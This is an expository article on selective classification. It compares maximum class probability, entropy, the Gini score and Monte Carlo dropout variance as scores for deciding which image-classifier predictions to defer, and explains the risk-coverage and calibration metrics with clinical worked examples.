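# Entropy, maximum class probability and dropout variance as signals for withholding a classifier's prediction

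## How a classifier decides which cases to defer, and how the choice is scored

An image classifier can withhold some of its predictions and pass those cases to a person or another system. Researchers call this selective classification, abstention, rejection or deferral, terms that mean much the same thing.

Suppose a clinic runs a classifier on all its scans and has a specialist with time to read one in five. The clinic wants the specialist to see as many of the classifier's mistakes as possible, but it does not know which predictions are wrong when it chooses the scans. It therefore computes an uncertainty score for each scan and sends the specialist those with the highest uncertainty. Three scores are common. Maximum class probability is the probability the classifier gives to the class it predicts, and a low value means high uncertainty. Predictive entropy is high when the classifier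 spreads its probability over several classes. Dropout variance measures how much the predicted class's probability varies when the network is run repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off each time.

The reject option is older than modern neural networks. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) identifies a 1990 system by Yann Le Cun and colleagues as apparently the first real application to use a score computed directly from a network's outputs. The argument for the reject option in medicine is that doctors ask a colleague when they meet an unusual case. Yet *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) found that four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning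 models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

### From raw scores to a ranked list

A neural classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier then predicts the first class, and its maximum class probability is about 0.67.

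A clinic defers cases by setting a threshold on the uncertainty score and withholding every prediction whose score is above it. Coverage is the share of cases on which the classifier still predicts, so a clinic that defers one scan in five has 80% coverage. Selective risk is the error rate on the cases that are not deferred, so it does not depend on how well the specialist handles the deferred ones. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), for example, deferred images went to a separate radiologist-review pathway and counted neither as diagnosed nor as correctly classified.

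The threshold can come from the specialist's capacity, as here, from a maximum acceptable risk, or from a penalty for abstaining. Kompa and colleagues describe a loss of 0 for a correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one and a value between 0 and 1 for withholding. Selective risk usually counts every mistake equally, but its definition allows other losses. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends using them because accuracy often misleads when some classes are rare. For graded diseases, researchers often prefer weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large grading errors more than small ones.

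However the threshold is set, which scans a clinic defers to a specialist at a given coverage depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. If the clinic doubles every score and also doubles its threshold, it defers the same scans. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show more generally that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the kept cases, and therefore the selective risk, unchanged at every coverage.

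### Ten scans and two errors

Suppose a classifier reads ten scans and gets two wrong. Two uncertainty scores, A and B, each rank the scans from most to least certain. The errors rank 9th and 10th under score A, and 6th and 10th under score B. The clinic can send two scans to a specialist, so it keeps the classifier's predictions for the first eight. The selective risk, which is the error rate among the kept predictions, is 0 under score A and 1/8 under score B.

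That comparison holds at 80% coverage only. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every coverage, and for ten scans it has ten points. The first five are zero under both scores. The rest are:

| Scans kept | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, score A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 2/10 |
| Selective risk, score B | 1/6 | 1/7 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 2/10 |

Under score B, deferring four scans gives a higher error rate among those kept (1/6) than deferring two (1/8), because the two extra deferrals remove correct predictions and leave the error in place.

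The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, compresses the curve into one number, and lower is better. With N cases it is the average of the N running error rates:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

where R_k is the error rate among the k most certain cases. Score A has an AURC of 0.0311 and score B one of 0.0746. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the measure and illustrated it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their network was wrong on about 29% of 10,000 test images. When it kept only the half with the highest maximum class probability, it was wrong on about 6%.

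Misclassification AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct prediction ranks as more certain than a randomly drawn wrong one. A perfect order gives 1, and a random order gives 0.5 on average. Eight correct predictions and two errors make 16 pairs. Score A ranks the correct prediction higher in all 16, so its AUROC is 1. Under score B, the error in 10th place ranks below all eight correct predictions, but the error in 6th place ranks below only five, so the AUROC is (8 + 5)/16, or about 0.81.

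Published AURC values are not always comparable, because implementations differ slightly. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages the running error rates as above and gives tied cases the risk expected under a random order, so the order of the data file does not affect the result. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses trapezoidal integration and divides by the width of the coverage range. It also computes AURC separately for each of five test folds, because each fold has its own calibration and a score of 0.9 in one may not be equivalent to 0.9 in another.

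### Calibration and ordering

People also want a classifier's confidence to match how often it is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this as calibration. For example, of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width. It averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The old network was close to calibrated, while the deeper one was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy.

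A deeper network can be less well calibrated without being worse at choosing cases to defer. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) shows why with a small simulation of 10,000 cases. Each case was given a random number x between 0 and 1, and the prediction was made correct with probability x. Two imaginary models predict the same labels but report different confidence. Model 1 has confidence x, which is exactly the chance that it is right. Model 2 has confidence 0.9 + 0.1x, so it is always at least 90% confident even though about half of its predictions are wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2, but the misclassification AUROC was 0.82 for both because they rank the cases in the same order. A clinic that wanted to defer half the cases would defer the same patients with either model,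 using a confidence cut-off of about 0.5 for Model 1 and 0.95 for Model 2.

The opposite case is a model that outputs 0.9 for every scan and is right on 90% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but useless for deferral because every scan has the same score. The clinic can only choose which scans to defer at random, so the risk-coverage curve is flat at 10% and the AUROC is 0.5.

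Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compare two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. The first is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong, which gives it an ECE of 0.4 and an AUROC of 1. An investor who ignores every prediction with a confidence of 0.4 can still act on 40% of the shares and never loses.

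Real networks show the same separation as these toy models. Galil and colleagues measured 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs. Overall, classifiers with better AUROC tended to have better (lower) ECE, but the rank correlation was only moderate, at −0.44. The direction of the relation varied between model families. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets, a standard type of convolutional network, but +0.76 among 28 XCiTs, a type of image transformer, so the XCiTs that ordered their predictions best were generally the worst calibrated.

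A low expected calibration error (ECE) is poor evidence that a classifier will defer the right cases. Calibration matters when people use the predicted probability itself, as with a weather forecaster who must give a probability and cannot abstain. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct calibration, divides all logits by one fitted number. With two classes this cannot affect error detection, but with three or more it can, although Bernhardt and colleagues argue that it never does.

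### Separating the score from the classifier

The ten-scan example held the classifier fixed and changed only the score. Comparisons between methods often change both, which makes AURC harder to interpret. At full coverage the risk-coverage curve ends at the classifier's overall error rate, so a more accurate classifier has an advantage unrelated to its uncertainty score. Cattelan and Silva point out that an AURC of 0.05 can be ideal for one classifier and random for another. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of cases and ranks cases at random has an AURC of 0.05, and one that is wrong on 30% but ranks every error last has almost the same AURC.

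Geifman and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by subtracting the best AURC that the classifier could have reached with its errors ranked last. For an overall error rate r, that best value is approximately

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

which comes to about 0.048 for their CIFAR-100 network. What remains after the subtraction is the excess AURC. In the ten-scan example score A is already the best possible order, so its excess is 0, and score B's is 0.0435.

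The correction is incomplete. Galil and colleagues took two models that each give every case the same confidence, and so have no ability to rank at all. One was right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Their excess AURCs were 0.318 and 0.178, although a measure of ranking alone should have tied them. Cattelan and Silva therefore divide the excess by the excess that a random order would have:

normalised AURC = (AURC − best AURC) / (r − best AURC)

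A perfect order now gives 0 and a random order gives 1, whatever the accuracy. Both models that cannot rank get 1, and score B gets about 0.26.

An ensemble of several networks is usually more accurate than a single network, so its risk-coverage curve can be lower even if it is no better at identifying its own mistakes. Misclassification AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't measure accuracy, so Bernhardt and colleagues chose it for their medical benchmark.

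In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) warn that some methods alter the classifier as well as the score, and that a method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect. Suppose that, in the example of ten scans, the classifier under score B now also gets the 9th scan wrong. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.90 because the new error is near the bottom of the list, where errors should be. AURC correctly worsens, from 0.075 to 0.096. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main measure because a hospital cares about undetected errors, and a classifier can reduce those either by making fewer errors or by flagging more of them.

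Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. They conflict much less when the classifier stays fixed. Maximum class probability and entropy can both be computed from a single pass through one network, with the same predictions and the same errors, so any difference in AURC between them comes from how they rank the cases. Averaging over repeated dropout passes, however, can change the predicted classes and therefore the set of errors.

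Even with the classifier fixed, AURC and AUROC can disagree, because they weight misplaced errors differently. Return to the ten scans and put the two errors in 1st and 10th place, then in 5th and 6th. Both orders have an AUROC of 0.5. Their AURCs are 0.30 and 0.15. An error at the very top of the list enters every running error rate, including the earliest ones, where it is one case out of one or two. Traub and colleagues regard this as a flaw. They propose replacing selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all cases that the classifier both keeps and gets wrong. The area under that curve, AUGRC, depends only on AUROC and the accuracy a:

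AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

By this measure the two orders tie. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six real datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, the entropy of dropout predictions ranked higher by AURC than a rival method with better accuracy and better ordering. A few very confident errors, out of 446 in all, accounted for most of the rival's AURC penalty, and the images behind them were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Medical labels are often disputed too, so a small gap in AURC between two scores deserves some suspicion.

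A clinic with a fixed amount of specialist time can avoid part of this argument by reading the curve at its own coverage, since a single summary can hide how accurate the classifier is there. Galil and colleagues compared two ImageNet classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and a vision transformer called ViT-B/32-SAM. The EfficientNet had better overall accuracy and a better AURC. But with maximum class probability as the score, it could not exceed 95% accuracy on the cases it kept, no matter how many it deferred, while the transformer did so at every coverage below 50%.

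## Maximum class probability and entropy: when they agree and when they differ

A classifier with K classes gives each image a list of K probabilities, p₁ to p_K, that add up to 1. Maximum class probability and entropy are two ways of reducing that list to one number. The Gini score is a third:

maximum class probability = the largest of the p_k

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

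Gini score = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

With K classes, maximum class probability ranges from 1/K, when all classes are equally likely, to 1. It measures confidence, so a clinic that wants an uncertainty score subtracts it from 1. Entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln K, when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a class with zero probability adds nothing. The Gini score ranges from 0 to 1 − 1/K and is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the predicted class probabilities will differ.

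For the earlier example, with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, 1 minus the top probability is 0.33, the entropy is 0.83 nats and the Gini score is 0.49. These measures are on different scales, so the useful comparison is how they rank a set of images.

Some published methods rank predictions in the same order as one of these scores. Cattelan and Silva show this for the two variants of Doctor, an error detector from 2021. When Doctor has access only to the network's outputs, one variant gives the same order as the Gini score and the other gives the same order as maximum class probability.

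### Two classes: always the same order

With two classes, one probability determines the other, and all three scores depend only on how far the probabilities are from an even split. Call that distance d, so that the two probabilities are 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d. Then

1 − maximum class probability = 0.5 − d

Gini score = 0.5 − 2d²

entropy = −(0.5 + d) ln(0.5 + d) − (0.5 − d) ln(0.5 − d)

All three fall steadily as d goes from 0 to 0.5, so they rank any set of images identically. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) plots the Gini score and entropy for two classes, scaled to the same peak, and finds the curves very similar.

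So a clinic whose classifier only separates "refer" from "do not refer" defers the same patients whichever score it uses. If a study reports a difference between the scores on a two-class problem, something else must differ too. The researchers may have taken one score from a single pass through the network and the other from an average over dropout passes. Rounding can also cause a difference. The paper that introduced Doctor reported different results for maximum class probability and the Doctor variant that orders cases identically. Cattelan and Silva suspect numerical imprecision, because the calculation used a limited number of thresholds.

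### Three or more classes: room to disagree

With a third class the order can change. Take two images:

| Class probabilities | Maximum class probability | Entropy (nats) | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For the first image, the classifier's output makes two classes about equally likely and rules out the third. For the second, it slightly favours one class but rules out none. If a clinic can defer only one image, it defers the first when ranking by maximum class probability and the second when ranking by entropy or the Gini score.

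Maximum class probability does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Entropy depends heavily on this division, because it multiplies each probability p by −ln p, a weight that grows without limit as p shrinks. The weight is 0.7 for a class at 50%, 4.6 for a class at 1% and 6.9 for a class at 0.1%. The corresponding weight in the Gini score is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1, so small probabilities count for much less. When maximum class probability and entropy rank two predictions differently, the Gini ranking can therefore match either one. For example, a prediction with probabilities of 0.72, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07 has an entropy of 0.98 nats, well above the 0.69 of a 50/50 split between two classes. Its Gini score is 0.46, below the 0.50 of the 50/50 split, so the Gini score and maximum class probability both rank it as the more certain prediction.

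The more classes there are, the further the two main scores can diverge. For a given top probability m, entropy is highest when the other K − 1 classes share the rest equally:

highest entropy = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) + (1 − m) ln(K − 1)

The last term grows with the number of classes. With three classes, an image with a top probability as high as 0.77 can have higher entropy than one split evenly between two classes. This limit rises to about 0.83 with five classes and about 0.93 with 1,000. A clinic that deferred the highest-entropy images first could therefore defer an image on which the classifier was 93% confident before one on which it was 50% confident.

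These cases are extreme. If a network usually puts nearly all of the remaining probability on one other class, classifying each image is close to a two-class problem, and entropy and maximum class probability will rarely rank images differently.

### Chow's argument for maximum class probability

When the two scores disagree, a standard argument favors following maximum class probability. C. K. Chow set it out in 1970, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates and extends it. Suppose a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, a correct one 0, and a deferral some amount c between 0 and 1. If the top class has probability m, predicting it has an expected loss of 1 − m, so deferring is better when 1 − m is greater than c. With c = 0.2, the clinic should defer every image whose top probability is below 0.8. How the other classes share the remaining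 probability doesn't affect the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the exact top probability doesn't matter either, as long as it is known to be above or below the threshold. The clinic keeps the prediction whether the top probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

A clinic with a fixed number of specialist appointments may not be able to name a value for c. Franc and colleagues prove that the same rule is optimal without one, whether the aim is the lowest selective risk at a required coverage or the highest coverage at a tolerable selective risk. Suppose the clinic keeps the toss-up image, which has a 0.50 chance of being misclassified, and defers the image with the slight favourite, which has a 0.45 chance. Swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors among the kept cases by 0.05. The clinic can repeat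 such swaps until no image it keeps is more likely to be misclassified than one it defers, at which point it is ranking by maximum class probability.

The same holds for the whole risk-coverage curve. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove it by rewriting the area as a weighted sum. In the notation of AURC, let e_j be 1 if the j-th most certain prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

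AURC = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_N e_N) / N, where w_j = 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/N

The weight of an error shrinks down the list, from 2.93 in first place to 0.10 in last place when there are ten scans. The expected total is smallest when the predictions least likely to be wrong get the largest weights.

This argument assumes that the probabilities are the true chances for this particular image, that every mistake is equally bad, and that the clinic judges performance by an average over cases. If all three assumptions hold, no other score, including entropy, can do better than maximum class probability.

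### Are the probabilities the true chances?

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the true probabilities "impossible in practice", but ranking requires less. Franc and colleagues show that any score works if it orders images by their true expected loss. A network that is overconfident everywhere can still meet this condition, like the model in Bernhardt and colleagues' simulation, whose confidence never fell below 90%.

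But calibration is not enough to separate correct predictions from errors, as with the classifier that gave every scan a confidence of 0.9. When top probabilities are tied, another score might separate the cases. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 0.8 to equal numbers of sharp and blurred images, and is right on 95% of the sharp ones but only 65% of the blurred ones. Entropy would separate the two groups if the classifier spread the remaining 0.2 over more classes when an image was blurred. If it concentrated the 0.2 more for blurred images instead, their entropy would be lower, and withholding the predictions with the highest entropy would remove the more accurate ones first.

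There is good evidence that real networks break this premise. If the top probability were the true chance of being right, nothing else about the image could improve the ranking of predictions. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, improved it by combining maximum class probability with the distance between an image's internal features and those of correctly classified training images in the predicted class. They measured this distance using only the part of the features that the main directions of variation leave unexplained. Across five networks and many altered or unusual sets of test images, the combined score matched or beat maximum class probability in 382 of 385 comparisons by excess AURC.

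That extra information came from inside the network, before it produced any probabilities. Entropy is computed only from the probabilities. *ShiftGuard* tested whether entropy adds anything to maximum class probability by fitting a logistic regression that predicts errors from both. On CIFAR-10, the combination had a misclassification AUROC of 0.9235, against 0.9230 for maximum class probability alone. When the test images were resampled 2,000 times, the 95% interval for the difference included zero. So the premise is false, but entropy still has no clear advantage, at least on that network.

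### Do all mistakes cost the same?

In medicine, some errors are usually worse than others. Suppose that missing a disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. The classifier calls image A healthy with a probability of 0.92 and image B diseased with a probability of 0.6. The expected loss is 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 for A and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for B. Both predictions are better than the alternative, since calling A diseased would have an expected loss of 0.92 and calling B healthy would have one of 6. The clinic should therefore defer A first, but ranking by maximum class probability defers B first. Ranking by entropy or the Gini score does the same, because with two classes all three give the same order.

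Chow's reasoning still works here if the chance of error is replaced by the expected cost of the prediction. Franc and colleagues prove this for any loss and any fixed classifier, including one that does not choose its predictions well. The score to rank by is

expected loss = p₁ × L(1, ŷ) + p₂ × L(2, ŷ) + … + p_K × L(K, ŷ)

where ŷ is the predicted class and L(k, ŷ) is the cost of predicting ŷ when the truth is k. When every mistake costs 1, this is 1 minus the maximum class probability.

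The cost of deferral may also vary, for example if some patients would have to travel to see the specialist. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate deferral cost for each case. The clinic then compares each image's chance of error with that image's deferral cost, so it can no longer use a single threshold for all images.

### Is performance an average over cases?

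The swap argument works because each image contributes the same expected loss to selective risk, whichever other images the clinic keeps. This is not true of weighted kappa. Its correction for chance depends on the mix of grades among the kept images, so the benefit of deferring one image depends on which others are deferred. For instance, deferring the images most likely to be misclassified may remove most of the severe cases, and kappa can then fall even though the error rate improves. Chow's argument therefore does not show that either maximum class probability or entropy is the best score for kappa.

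### The loss that each score matches

Entropy can be justified in the same way as maximum class probability, but for a different loss. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) generalises entropy to any decision problem, defining it as the smallest expected loss that a decision-maker can achieve when the probabilities are known. Each loss produces its own uncertainty score, and three common losses produce the three scores here.

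The 0-1 loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Predicting the most probable class minimizes the expected loss, which is then 1 − max p_k.

Log loss scores the whole list of probabilities. If the true class is y, the loss is −ln p_y, which is large when the classifier gives y a low probability. If the probabilities are correct, class k occurs with probability p_k, so the expected loss is the sum of p_k × (−ln p_k) over all classes, which is the entropy.

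The Brier score also judges the whole list. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the true class is y, this comes to

1 − 2p_y + (p₁² + … + p_K²)

The average of p_y over the possible true classes is p₁² + … + p_K², so the expected loss is 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²), which is the Gini score. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) give the same three pairings in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*.

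Of the two images with three classes, the toss-up has a log loss of 0.69 whichever of its two likely classes is true. The other has a log loss of 0.60 if the predicted class is true and 1.49 otherwise, for an expected loss of 1.00. A doctor who uses all the class probabilities, perhaps to decide which conditions to test for next, therefore has more reason to want help with the second image, but a clinic that acts only on the predicted class will be wrong more often on images like the first.

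A clinic should therefore choose the score that matches the loss it cares about. In their paper on selective prediction, Hofman and colleagues tested this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land from map data. They deferred cases using each of the three scores and measured the loss on the remaining cases with each of the three loss functions. The matching score ranked cases best for every loss, and the choice of score mattered most for 0-1 loss. They caution that poor probability estimates make the ranking less reliable and reduce the gain. The experiment used tabular data and an ensemble, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't show how large the effect is for a single image network.

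### Ordered grades

Doctors grade some diseases on an ordered scale, such as 0 for no disease to 4 for the most severe form. Neither main score takes that order into account. Consider two images for which the classifier gives these probabilities for grades 0 to 4:

- 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0
- 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5

Both predictions have a maximum class probability of 0.5, an entropy of 0.69 nats and the same Gini score. All three scores depend only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which grades they are assigned to. If the classifier predicts grade 0 in both cases, the first prediction can be wrong by only one grade, so its expected squared error is 0.5 × 1² = 0.5. The second is wrong by four grades if the patient has the most severe form of the disease, so its expected squared error is 0.5 × 4² = 8.

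The scores can also put such cases in the wrong order. If the second image's probabilities were 0.7 for grade 0 and 0.3 for grade 4, its top probability would be higher than the first image's and its entropy would be lower, at 0.61 nats. A clinic using any of the three scores would then defer the first image before the second, even though the second image's expected squared error would still be 4.8, almost ten times the first's.

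The theory already supplies a remedy, which is to rank by the expected loss of the prediction with squared distance as the loss:

p₀(0 − ŷ)² + p₁(1 − ŷ)² + … + p₄(4 − ŷ)²

This uses the same five probabilities and needs no retraining. The expected squared error also depends on which grade is predicted. For the image split evenly between grades 0 and 4, predicting grade 2 instead of either one would reduce the expected squared error from 8 to 4, even though the classifier gives grade 2 a probability of zero. Few doctors would want that prediction, and the case is an obvious one to defer.

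### Results on image classifiers

The largest direct comparison of the two scores comes from Cattelan and Silva, who first published it in 2023. They took 84 networks that others had trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and left their weights and predictions unchanged. They randomly split the 50,000 validation images into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and did this ten times. The scores below needed no tuning. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, so it ignores all other classes.

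| Score | VGG16, normalised AURC | VGG16, AUROC | EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalised AURC | EfficientNet-V2-XL, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.184 | 0.87 | 0.440 | 0.77 |
| Gini score | 0.186 | 0.86 | 0.449 | 0.77 |
| Entropy | 0.197 | 0.86 | 0.597 | 0.69 |
| Logit margin | 0.205 | 0.85 | 0.194 | 0.86 |

Normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect ordering of predictions and 1 for a random one. On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, entropy was slightly worse than maximum class probability. On EfficientNet-V2-XL it was much worse, and its ordering was closer to random than to perfect. Cattelan and Silva chose these two networks deliberately. EfficientNet-V2-XL is an extreme case because it had the worst AUROC of all the classifiers that Galil and colleagues reported.

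Neither entropy nor the Gini score improved on maximum class probability by more than 0.01 in normalised AURC on any of the 84 networks. The average gain, which counts smaller improvements and any deterioration as zero, was therefore zero for both scores, compared with 0.055 for the logit margin. Because this average ignores deterioration, it doesn't show how often entropy did harm.

Cattelan and Silva argue that some networks give too much probability to very unlikely classes. In EfficientNet-B3, a smaller relative of EfficientNet-V2-XL, the classes ranked 100th and below together received about twice the probability of the runner-up. This excess lowers the maximum class probability a little but raises entropy a lot, because entropy gives small probabilities the largest weights. The logit margin ignores it, which may explain the margin's success. Cattelan and Silva suspect the cause is training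 methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1. If they are right, the problem lies more in the probabilities than in the scores. Consistent with this, entropy catches up on EfficientNet-V2-XL once the logits are divided by a temperature chosen to minimise AURC.

Recent work has not overturned the result. Shin and Kim (October 2026) still treat maximum class probability as the standard baseline. Citing an earlier benchmark, they say that none of the scores computed from the logits, including Doctor and GEN (a generalised form of entropy), consistently beats it.

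With fewer classes, the gap can vanish. *ShiftGuard*, from November 2026, compared the two scores on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using a ResNet-18 that was right on 92.9% of the 10,000 test images. The AUROC was 0.9230 for maximum class probability and 0.9233 for entropy, and the AURCs were 0.00860 and 0.00857. The rank correlation between the scores rounded to 1.000. Both scores left the same number of errors among the kept cases at 50%, 70% and 80% coverage (8, 43 and 98), while at 90% maximum class probability left 283 and entropy 281. The 95% interval for the difference in AUROC ran from −0.00002 to 0.00067, so it is uncertain which score has the higher AUROC.

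Most medical classifiers have much closer to ten classes than 1,000, so a near-tie between the two scores is more likely for them. But the ShiftGuard result comes from one network trained once on small everyday photographs. A medical network trained with softened labels could still give unlikely classes too much probability. A clinic can check for this by computing both scores on its own labelled images.

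## Dropout variance: what repeated noisy passes measure

Unlike maximum class probability and entropy, dropout variance needs many passes over the same image.

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, where a network learns quirks of the training images that do not recur in new ones. At each training step, the software switches off a random set of the network's units by setting their outputs to zero. The dropout rate is each unit's chance of being switched off, for example 0.5. Normally the software turns dropout off after training and scales the weights to compensate, so the same image always gets the same probabilities.

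Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. They called the method MC dropout, short for Monte Carlo dropout, because it estimates by random sampling. To get a dropout variance for one scan, a clinic would:

1. Run the scan through the network with a random selection of units off, and record the probability of every class.
2. Repeat this with a new random selection each time, for example until there are 100 passes.
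3. Average the probabilities over the passes and predict the class with the highest average.
4. Compute the variance of that class's probability over the passes.

If q₁ to q_T are the predicted class's probabilities in T passes and p is their average, then

dropout variance = [(q₁ − p)² + … + (q_T − p)²] / T

The clinic can also keep the prediction from a pass without dropout and use the noisy passes only for the score, which leaves the classifier's errors unchanged. The extra computation is often modest. The passes can run in parallel, and if dropout is applied only to the last layer's input, only that layer has to run again.

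Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the method on LeNet, a small network they trained to read handwritten digits. They rotated an image of a 1 in steps to make 12 versions and ran each through the network 100 times, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. The network classified the first five versions as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the two it classified as 5, the probabilities varied widely from pass to pass. Gal and Ghahramani argue that a person should label such an image. The passes can therefore disagree where the prediction is doubtful, but one rotated digit is too little evidence to judge how well disagreement identifies errors in general.

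### Four scores with one name

The same set of passes gives at least four uncertainty scores:

- the top probability of the average output
- the entropy of the average output
- the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the single passes
- the variance of the predicted class's probability

Averaging comes first in the top two, so they ignore how the passes differed. Mutual information and variance measure only the differences. Take three scans and a classifier with two classes, "disease" and "healthy":

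| Scan | Probability of disease in successive passes | Top probability of average | Entropy of average (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0, … | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Scans A and C tie as the most uncertain by top probability or entropy, and B is the least uncertain. C is the most uncertain by mutual information or variance, followed by B and then A.

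Mutual information and variance can also rank scans differently, because mutual information gives more weight to differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. A scan whose predicted probability alternates between 0.98 and 1.0 has the same variance as one whose probability alternates between 0.49 and 0.51, but about 35 times the mutual information.

Researchers have used the name "MC dropout" for several of these scores. For classification, Gal and Ghahramani suggested entropy or the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that do not predict the most common class. In *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2019) rejected predictions by the entropy of the average class probabilities over 25 passes. They also report that MC dropout lowered the expected calibration error of a 101-layer network on CIFAR-100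 from 29.6% to 24.6%, but they calculated that error from the highest average probability. They report no results for variance. A good result for one of these scores is therefore not evidence for another, and readers have to check which formula each paper uses before comparing results for "MC dropout".

### What variance leaves out

With two classes, the relation between average and variance is exact. If q is the probability of disease in one pass and p is its average over passes, the law of total variance gives

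p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The average of q(1 − q) is p minus the average of q², and the variance of q is the average of q² minus p². Adding them cancels the average of q² and leaves p − p², which proves the result.

The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. It is largest when p is 0.5, and it ranks scans in the same order as maximum class probability, entropy and the Gini score computed from the average. On the right, the average of q(1 − q) is the uncertainty within each pass, and the variance is the disagreement between passes, which is the only part that dropout variance measures.

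For scan A, the total is 0.25, all of it within the passes. For scan B, the total is 0.09, with 0.08 within the passes and 0.01 from disagreement between them. If the probabilities averaged over the passes are the true ones, the classifier is wrong on half of the scans like A and a tenth of those like B. Yet a clinic that ranks scans by the variance between passes would defer B first, and it would keep the prediction for A even if it deferred every scan on which the passes differed at all.

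Variance can't exceed p(1 − p), where p is the top average probability, so a high variance limits how large p can be. For example, a scan with a variance of 0.09 must have a p of 0.9 or less. With a low variance, p can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

With more classes, the Gini score of the average output still equals the average Gini score of the single passes plus the sum of the variances of all the class probabilities. Dropout variance, as usually computed, includes only the variance for the predicted class.

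### The Bayesian reading

The reason for deliberately discarding most of the uncertainty comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution over all possible network weights and updates it with the training data to get the posterior. It then averages predictions over the posterior instead of relying on one set of weights. Where plausible weights lead to different predictions, the training data do not determine the answer.

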